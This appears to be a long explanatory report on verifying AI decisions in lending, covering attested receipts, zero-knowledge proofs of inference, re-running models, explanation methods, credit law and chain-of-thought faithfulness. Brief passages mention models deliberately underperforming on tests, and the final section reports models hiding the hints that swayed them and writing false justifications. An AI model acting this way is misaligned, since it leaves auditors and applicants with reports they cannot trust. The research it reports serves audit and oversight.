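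*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for recording such evidence about a single answer. Like Chueayen's proposal, it is an Internet-Draft, but its receipts also contain hashes of the model files and the response, plus a hash that links to the hardware's signed document. Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how a reader could confirm them. The reader has to trust the program for the model's name, the policy version and the time. A reader who has the request, the response or a known-good hash of the model can compare it directly with the matching field. The measurements are meaningful only after the reader has checked the hardware's document.

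Tsyrulnikov lists several gaps that remain even when every check passes. The hashes identify the request and response, but proof that the response was generated from that request depends on the measured program's code being correct. The model hash identifies the model files, but the software may change the weights' precision after loading them. The hardware usually signs its attestation document when the program starts, so a receipt doesn't prove when a particular answer was produced. The format also covers only the main processor, so an auditor would need separate evidence about the GPUs on which large language models normally run.

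### Attaching a test result to the model in use

The bank may want to know whether the model it is using is the one that passed an auditor's tests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to connect the two when the auditor won't reveal the test questions and the provider won't reveal the weights:

1. Preparation, which is optional: the provider loads its model into a TEE, which quantizes it, meaning that it stores the weights with fewer digits. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and smaller models.
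2. Audit: the provider sends its encrypted model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the tests and signs the result together with hashes of the model, code and questions. A public log stores the signed result.
3. Use: another TEE fetches that result and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash doesn't match. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that connects the model, prompt, answer and test result.

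The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
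| No TEE, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.) The TEE therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without it, and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 instead of 48, but that matches the ratio between the processor without a TEE and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times on GPUs that support this kind of isolation.

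The accuracy column also matters for the preparation step. The GPU version differed in context size as well as precision, so quantization may not explain the whole 7.5-point gap. But if a user talks to the original model, a score for the smaller one does not measure the model they are using.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the steps on several companies' hardware so that users can choose whose signature to trust. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, because a single broken TEE could expose the weights and the test questions. Jin and colleagues report that other researchers have used TEEs to sign "property cards" for a model's measured accuracy or fairness.

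### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check y = f(W, x) without trusting a hardware company or seeing the weights. The provider commits to the weights once. It then translates the model into equations over whole numbers. Additions and multiplications convert directly, while steps such as exponentials become lookups in fixed tables. For each request, the provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate results and generates a proof that they satisfy every equation. The reader checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

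Checking can take far less work than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that

A × B = C, with A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 51],

where semicolons separate rows. The last entry should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and multiplies both sides by them. B times (3, 5) is (45, 61), and A times that is (167, 379). But C times (3, 5) is (167, 384), so the claim is false. For matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication needs a billion multiplications and this check needs three million. Proof systems apply related random checks to committed values, so the reader never sees the matrices.

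The translation has to stop a dishonest provider from using modular arithmetic to make a false calculation pass. Solberg's system, Sable, calculates modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so numbers that reach the prime start again from zero, like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2. Solberg therefore proves a limit on every quantity so that neither side of an equation can reach the prime.

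Proofs have become much faster and now cover far larger models. The system in Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* (2025) proves GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Solberg. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a previous system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

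| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one pass | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s, one core |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 s, 24 threads |

Speeds still vary widely with the method and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large on 16 tokens, using 32 processor threads.

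A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary software processing the same text. A lender may be able to afford this. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so proving all 9,000 of the bank's quarterly assessments would cost about $576 and occupy one GPU for less than ten days.

A more serious limit is that both systems prove an integer version of the model, whereas providers normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at only 86.3% of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, with FlashProve, none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point system matched the integer model's top choice at every token. The provider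 therefore has to serve the integer version to its customers. For some uses, this may reduce quality only slightly. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the 16-bit versions on a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which might not be enough for the bank's policy and an application together. By default, a proof checks a single token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token but doesn't require each to be the model's top choice. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and where it stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. The bank would reach that number in just over two quarters. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

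Proving only a sample of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this to individual layers of models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result for the largest model comes from one run. Song's proposal leaves the provider's floating-point system unchanged and later checks random blocks of its work, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main timed proof so far took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

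### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the computation, but may get a different output even if the original claim was true. As with training, the order of additions affects rounding. That order can change with the type of GPU and with the number of customers' requests the server processes together in a batch. Some models also route each token to one of several sub-networks, and the choice can depend on other requests in the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same model received one input 1,000 times, always chose the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

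Special software can remove this variation if the model, program and hardware stay the same, and the auditor can then require an exact match. Otherwise, the auditor has to allow some difference.

In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the auditor reruns the model with the provider's random seed. The model gives each possible token a score, the seed determines a random number to add to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.32 for "refuse", 5.31 for "decline" and 3.10 for "approve". Rounding could easily explain a provider's output of "decline", which is only 0.01 below the highest total, but almost certainly can't explain "approve", which is 2.22 below it.

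The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens. To set the threshold, the auditor first runs the approved model on trusted machines, including every type of GPU the provider may use, and measures how large the average gap gets. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method separated 4-bit versions from the approved model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking an answer is often 3 to 5 times faster than writing it, because the model can process the finished text all at once.

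A wider tolerance makes small changes harder to catch. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU for one Qwen model, the results of honest runs varied more, and runs with a slightly higher randomness setting became hard to distinguish from them.

The provider can also send fingerprints of the numbers inside the model as it runs. *TOPLOC* uses 258 bytes per 32 tokens and reports no errors in detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold failed to detect small changes such as quantization, while their own fingerprints detected 4-bit versions of a model from two tokens. But fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could write a refusal by hand, run it through the approved model and submit valid fingerprints.

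### Detecting a substitute from its answers

A customer of a closed model does not have its weights, so the provider's answers are the only evidence of which model ran. If a trusted copy exists, the customer can compare many of these answers with answers from the copy. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues (2025) that makes this comparison without access to either model's internals.

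*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how to audit model substitution behind an interface. Song cites it for the point that visible text alone can't reveal a substitute that the provider uses only rarely. Suppose, for example, that the approved model recommends refusal for 40% of a set of test applications and a cheaper model for 50%. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, the customer needs about 190 queries for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider uses it for one request in ten, the overall refusal rate rises only to 41%, and the customer needs about 19,000 queries for the same chance of detecting it. A provider that recognised the test queries could also send all of them to the approved model.

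### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What the reader must trust | Cost | What a successful check supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The hardware company, often the cloud provider, and the code of f | 2.2 times an ordinary processor in the Llama prototype; perhaps 5 times on suitable GPUs | A known program produced y from x, using W if the program hashed it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking software | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time for FlashProve | y, or the part of it checked, fits an integer version of the model with committed weights |
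| Re-running | The auditor, who needs the weights, the full input and usually the seed | One fast pass for each answer checked | y fits the approved model within a tolerance |

For a bank that runs an open-weight model, re-running a random sample of assessments seems the best value. A bank that rents a closed model needs the provider's cooperation. Attestation is currently more practical to request than a proof because it handles long prompts and doesn't require an integer version of the model. Proofs may become the more practical option if their context limits rise. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that proofs could also reveal tampering by insiders, which gives developers their own reason to invest in them.

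### Correct computation and good decisions

None of these methods shows that f is accurate, fair or free of unwanted behaviour. If the bank's model recommends refusal because of an applicant's postcode, y = f(W, x) still holds and the proof is still valid. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that a credential verifying what an AI agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Likewise, a proof that software computed an explanation correctly doesn't show that the explanation method is good.

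An attested benchmark result adds evidence about a model's behaviour, but that evidence is only as good as the benchmark. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the model scored 51.4% on general knowledge if the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and 57.4% if they left them out. The hardware would sign either figure. In the toxicity benchmark, 1.78% of prompts were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, or about nine in a sample of 500. A low rate of toxic answers is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles such attempts. Some models also deliberately perform worse in tests, and a matching hash can't rule that out.

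The bank's auditor could load a test more relevant to applicants into the TEE, such as the 2,000 applications in which only the postcode changes. The signed result would then show how the model the bank uses responds to those changes. But the test would have to include the bank's own instructions to the model, since the same weights may treat a postcode differently under a different prompt.

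## Explanations given for a decision

Even a valid proof that the approved model produced a refusal doesn't tell the applicant why the bank refused. For that, the bank sends an explanation, meaning an account of the decision's reasons for a reader. Most explanations take one of four forms:

- Reason codes: short standard phrases, such as "debt payments too high for income".
- Feature attributions: a number for each input, showing how far it pushed the result up or down.
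- Counterfactuals: a change that would have altered the result, such as "with 200 less monthly debt you would have been approved".
- Written reasons: a paragraph of prose, often from a language model.

The bank may make four claims about any of them:

- Issuance: the bank sent this explanation to this applicant.
- Computation: the method that the bank declared produced the explanation from the model that the bank committed to.
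- Local accuracy: the explanation describes how the model behaves on similar applications.
- Cause: the explanation states what produced this decision.

A signed copy of the letter explaining a decision and the mailing company's record can settle whether the letter was issued. Whether anyone can check other claims about the explanation depends mostly on the model.

### A score that applicants can add up

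A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. If the points are public, outsiders can check all four claims. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced such a score on 17 March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, while the previous score used about 250 data attributes, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. SCHUFA tells consumers that they can easily add up the points themselves. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the minimum and maximum points for each criterion, and the maximums add up to 999.

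Suppose an applicant moved house three months ago and has applied for three bank accounts this year, more than a month apart. They have no mortgage and have never had an instalment loan.

| Criterion | Applicant | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries for accounts and cards, past 12 months | Three | 0 | 117 |
| Time at current address | Three months | 0 | 94 |
| Mortgage | None | 0 | 55 |
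| Instalment-loan status | Never had one | 9 | 19 |
| The other eight criteria | Full marks | 714 | 714 |
| Total | | 723 | 999 |

If a lender approves applicants solely on whether they have at least 750 points, this applicant, with 723, is 27 short. The applicant lost 117 points for the enquiries, 94 for the new address, 55 for having no mortgage and 10 for having no repaid loan. Avoiding any one of the three largest losses would have raised the total above 750, but a repaid loan alone would have raised it only to 733. Anyone with the table can repeat the sum or change a fact and see the effect.

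The bank's software gate is even simpler. It refused the loan because payments of 1,950 are 45% of the applicant's monthly income, and payments 87 lower would have brought the ratio under the 43% limit. When disclosed rules are this simple, evidence of what ran is also evidence of why it produced that result. Such rules are the main exception to any sharp distinction between checking a process and checking its reasoning.

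Someone still has to decide which reasons count as the main ones. Measured against the maximum points, the new address is the applicant's second-largest loss. The missing mortgage comes second if the comparison is with the average approved customer, who might score 80 for enquiries, 40 for address and 50 for a mortgage. The applicant can redo the ranking either way because the points are public.

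An applicant who can add up their new SCHUFA score may still not learn why a bank refused them, because the bank may not have used that score or may also have applied its own criteria, such as income. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were to use the new score at first, and that banks would not use it until 2028.

A scorecard also doesn't justify its weights. People can learn that a recent move lowered their score by 94 points without learning whether it should have. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analysed complaints from March to May 2026. Some people couldn't tell why their rating had dropped in the changeover. One had over 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. These were selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

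### Fitting a line to a complex model

Now take an applicant with a debt ratio of 39%, whom the gate would pass but the bank's model recommends refusing. There is no table of points to consult. One popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), builds something like a small scorecard that imitates the model near this one application. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the steps:

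1. Make many slightly changed copies of the application. Their main experiments used 300.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The usual weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Find the linear formula that best matches the model's answers.
5. Report the inputs with the largest coefficients, such as the top five.

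In step 4, LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

where zᵢ is a copy, πᵢ is its weight and f(zᵢ) is the model's answer. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero and keeps the explanation short.

Applying LIME to the gate, whose rule is known, shows what can go wrong. For the original applicant, with payments of 1,950 a month, the gate refuses below an income of about 54,419 and approves above it. This example counts refusal as 0 and approval as 1, and ignores the weights and the penalty. If LIME samples incomes of 51,000 and 53,000, both results are 0, so the line is flat and income appears not to matter. If it samples 48,000 and 56,000, the results are 0 and 1, and the line rises by an eighth for every extra 1,000 of income.

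The flat line is locally accurate, because changing this applicant's income by 1,000 makes no difference. But it is badly wrong about the cause of the decision, since the gate used only income and debt payments. Yadav and colleagues discuss this problem and test a variant, BorderLIME, that first searches for a nearby point where the model gives the opposite answer and then explains the model's behaviour around that point.

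### Proving that the bank followed its method

A bank that keeps its model secret could compute the explanation from a different model, or choose whichever settings produce the most convenient reasons. ExpProof is designed to prevent both. It works as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
2. The bank commits to a secret random number, and the applicant sends another with their request. The sum of the two determines the changed copies, so neither side can pick them.
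3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof covers the copies, the model's answers, the closeness weights and the linear fit.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitments.

Searching for the best fit inside a proof would be slow, so the bank proves only that its fit is close to the best. For this kind of problem, the bank can calculate a lower bound on the penalised error that any formula could achieve. If the bank's penalised error is only slightly above that bound, no other formula can be much better.

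Generating a proof with standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. With BorderLIME, generating a proof took 4.85 minutes and checking it took 0.30 seconds. These times are for neural networks with two layers of 16 units and between 14 and 23 inputs, which are tiny compared with a language model. If the bank had to prove 300 extra runs of its language model at the 6.4 cents per request that Solberg reports for Sable, one explanation would cost about $19, not counting the cost of proving the fit. The bank would also have to define what counts as a "slightly changed copy" of a cover letter.

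A verified proof establishes the computation claim but not cause, because the misleading flat line for the gate could have a valid proof. Local accuracy needs a measurement outside the proof. Yadav and colleagues sampled 1,000 points near an application and counted how often the formula and the model agreed. They acknowledge that a developer can train a model to make biased predictions while its explanations look harmless, and ExpProof would still verify those explanations.

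### Opposed interests and competing methods

ExpProof responds to an argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). A developer fixing its own model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank whose refused applicant may sue wants one that is hard to contest. According to Bordt and colleagues, methods that explain a complex model after the fact leave the bank so many reasonable choices that it can get such an explanation without breaking any rule. They also argue that a complex model generally has no unique "true reason" to check the explanation against.

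One demonstration applied four methods to the same person, model and data. SHAP, a widely used method, gave the first input a large share of the credit, while a counterfactual method gave the most to the ninth. SHAP compares a case with a reference group and divides the difference in the model's output among the inputs, so the result depends on the group. Suppose a model adds one point for every 1,000 of income. For someone earning 52,000, income contributes +4 points when compared with applicants who average 48,000, and −13 when compared with approved customers who average 65,000. Both figures are correct, and the bank can choose which one to send.

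Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) focuses on cases where models agree and still finds differences in their SHAP attributions. These differences don't necessarily mean that the explanations are wrong. Two loan officers can refuse the same person for different reasons, and perhaps two models can too. But if a bank chooses among several equally accurate models, its choice also determines the reasons that applicants receive.

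*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also reports that methods disagree. It cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable (1 would mean identical rankings). But the paper argues that many such comparisons are between methods that calculate different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. Disagreement suggests a fault only when the methods share the same baseline and other settings, or when one method gives different answers on repeated runs.

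*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP, give somewhat different attributions when re-run on the same input. An auditor who wants to reproduce an explanation exactly therefore needs the random seed as well as the settings. *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include German credit data, finds that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagree even on whether an input counted for or against a result. It suggests treating agreement between methods as a practical sign of robustness. That seems reasonable for deciding which cases to investigate, although methods that agree could share a weakness.

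If a bank had to commit to the method, settings and reference group in advance, it could not choose them after seeing the case. The bank could still choose a combination that tends to produce convenient reasons, so letting the regulator choose would be safer. The bank's letter could then state that a named method with named settings ranked debt payments first. An auditor can check that statement, but not the broader claim that debt payments were the main reason.

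### Testing what an explanation predicts

Counterfactuals avoid some of these difficulties because each one is a prediction that an auditor can test. If the original applicant's monthly debt payments were 200 lower, they would total 1,750 and the ratio would be 40.4%, so the application would pass the gate. To test the claim "you would have been approved", the auditor also has to re-run the model on the changed application, many times if its answers vary. The officer's sign-off is harder to repeat. If the officer often overrules the model, the bank should claim only that the automated part would have recommended approval.

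Testing can show whether a counterfactual is true, but not whether the bank chose a fair one to disclose. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. If less debt and a different postcode would each have led to approval, the bank can mention only the debt and still be telling the truth. A regulator could guard against this by listing in advance the changes, including a different postcode, that the bank must test for every refusal.

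Reasons written by a language model are easy to read, but the only part of the method that anyone could declare and repeat is the prompt that requested them. The methods for verifying computation can show that a particular model wrote the letter, but they show little about why the bank refused, especially if the model wrote the letter in a separate run after the decision. An auditor can still check any figures in the letter against the record and test whether changing a factor cited in the letter changes the result.

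### What the law asks for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require US lenders to tell refused applicants the "specific, principal reasons" for the decision, even when the lender uses a complex algorithm. The CFPB confirmed this in a 2022 circular, according to Visbanking's *CFPB*. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a circular of 5 May 2026 to the same effect, though the article may have misdated the 2022 one. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes to the regulation in 2026, none of which concerns the notices that give applicants these reasons.

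An auditor can check whether the bank sent a notice, whether the reasons given were specific, and whether the facts in the notice match the record. Some false reasons are also easy to catch, such as a short employment history when the system never received an employment history. For a scorecard, an auditor can determine whether a reason was "principal" once someone fixes the reference point, but for a complex model the answer depends on the attribution method.

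In the leading EU case, C-203/22, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) interprets the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Under the ruling, the company must explain the method it actually used, clearly enough for people to tell which of their data were used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual.

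Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026, in four cases about letters from 2023. If a score decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). SCHUFA can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. It still won its appeals because the lower court hadn't established that the scores had harmed the claimants, and that court must now rehear the cases. A German law in force since 20 November requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not a score caused harm, according to Reuters (2026, *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht*).

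The EU's new consumer credit rules began to apply on the same day. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a borrower can now ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment if it involved any automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on such processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, whose requirements for credit assessment start in December 2027, adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

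Parts of these duties are easy to audit. Input records can show which data the company used, and re-runs can test how a change would have affected the decision. It is much harder to audit "how" a complex model used the data, because the answer again depends on the method. An inadequate explanation can also bring a penalty. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that a European data protection authority recently fined an online platform partly for failing to be transparent about automatic account deactivations, though the platform can still appeal.

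The EU court's rule on trade secrets may help more than any explanation method. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. If the regulator can query the bank's model, it can run the postcode test itself.

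## Written reasoning traces as evidence

The bank may also offer the text its language model wrote before recommending refusal. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the refused applicant, it might read: "Income is 52,000, or 4,333 a month. Payments are 1,950, which is 45%. The limit is 43%. Recommend refusal."

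A bank that presents this text as evidence could be making any of four claims:

- Authorship: the model produced this text.
- Order: the model wrote it before the answer.
- Dependence: the answer depended on it.
- Coverage: it leaves out nothing that mattered to the answer.

A signed log can establish which model wrote a reasoning trace and in what order. A language model generates one token at a time, each computed from the ones before it, so the log records the tokens in the order the model wrote them. The methods for checking computation apply to a trace as they do to any other output. Dai and colleagues showed that the software around an agent can drop some of what the model wrote, so the log should come from whoever runs the model.

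The log also has to contain the raw trace, because if a provider releases only a summary, a signature on it proves nothing about the trace itself. Even professional testers sometimes lack access to traces. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but couldn't see the traces of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

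The order of entries in a log also doesn't show that the written reasoning led to the decision. A refusal could already be determined before the model writes a word, and the trace would still appear first. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean dependence and coverage, and neither can be established from a log.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace mentions what influenced an answer, researchers usually add something to the prompt that shouldn't matter, check whether it changes the answer, and look for a mention of it in the trace.

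Suppose an auditor takes 200 applications that the bank's model would approve and adds the line "The branch manager expects this one to be refused" to each. The model switches to refusal on 50 of them. It mentions the manager in 30 of those traces, so its acknowledgement rate is 60%. In the other 20, it gives a different reason, even though the added line caused the refusal. The rate excludes the 150 applications where the decision didn't change.

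*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted cues such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a trace is complete. The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports that the models often wrote false justifications for those answers, and *Lie to Me* reports that they mentioned the hint less than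 2% of the time.

Young's own study is much larger, covering 12 open-weight models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models swayed by a user's suggestion, the kind closest to the branch manager's remark, acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

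Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor therefore can't look up a single acknowledgment rate and apply it.

An auditor should probably read both the reasoning traces and the final answers, because they can differ in what they acknowledge. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though the gap may arise because final answers are shorter. The pattern was less clear for GPT-6 Astra. On one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted its answers over many runs, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's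 did.

The method tests only the influences that the auditor knows to plant. A model that reliably mentions the branch manager may still never mention the postcode, even if the postcode affects its decisions.

### Judges who disagree

Someone also has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. If the trace reads "The manager expects a refusal. Let me check the figures. The applicant changed jobs recently, so refuse", readers might disagree about whether it acknowledges the hint.

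In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young applied three automated classification methods to the same 10,276 cases. The resulting rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. For hints given as a user's suggestion, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges each answer "acknowledged" half the time, a kappa of 0.06 means they agree in 53% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

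Better classifiers may narrow that gap, but researchers also disagree about the more basic question of what to measure. In a July 2026 paper described by Exame, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures.

In the loan example, the manager's remark might lead the model to dwell on a recent job change, write three sentences about it, and refuse the loan because of those sentences. The answer then depends on the trace, but the trace omits the remark that prompted it. The trace would therefore count as "faithful" under a measure of dependence but not under a measure of coverage.

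A bank that wants to attest to the faithfulness of a model's reasoning traces could meet the IAASB's reliability test by fixing the hints, questions and classifier in advance, because two auditors would then calculate the same rate. But nobody has established which classifier is right, and in Young's data the choice of classifier alone changed the rate by up to 12.9 points. An auditor could therefore check the claim that "the model acknowledged 60% of planted hints under protocol P", but not yet the broader claim that the model's traces are faithful.

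### Removing a step

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the reasoning trace by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short and paraphrased traces from Claude models and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answers varied a lot from task to task.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this sentence by sentence for 16 models on up to six tasks. Their method needs no access to a model's weights and costs $1 to $2 per model per task:

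1. The model answers a question with written steps.
2. The researchers delete one step and ask for the answer again. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
3. They present one step alone. Sufficiency is the share of steps that restore the original answer by themselves.
4. They multiply necessity by (1 − sufficiency). A high score means that the answer needed most of the steps and that no single step was enough.

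The table gives results for six of the models on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and solving school-level maths problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
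| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three kinds. In genuine reasoning, writing out steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter, as with o4-mini on five of the six tasks. In scaffolding, writing out steps improves accuracy but no particular step matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the maths problems with written steps and 2% without, yet removing any one step rarely changed its answer. In decoration, writing out steps doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters, as with GPT-5.4 on film reviews.

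Some of these figures are doubtful. The review task has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would restore its original answer about half the time. o4-mini did so 1.6% of the time when given one of its own steps. Kimi-K2.5 was right 3% of the time when asked to judge reviews without writing steps. Scores this far below chance suggest that many of these runs produced no readable answer, and that the test counted them as changed or wrong answers. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats to rule this out for Kimi-K2.5, but it scored 0% with all three, which if anything makes this explanation more likely.

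This problem affects the low necessity scores less, because a run with no readable answer can't be mistaken for an unchanged answer. The result for GPT-5.4 is therefore more reliable than the one for o4-mini.

A low score doesn't prove that the text had no effect on the decision. If the loan trace contains both "payments are 45% of income" and "this is over the limit", either sentence is enough to justify refusal, so deleting only one may not change the outcome. As with documents that state the same income, an auditor would have to remove the overlapping steps together, and even then the model might work them out again before answering.

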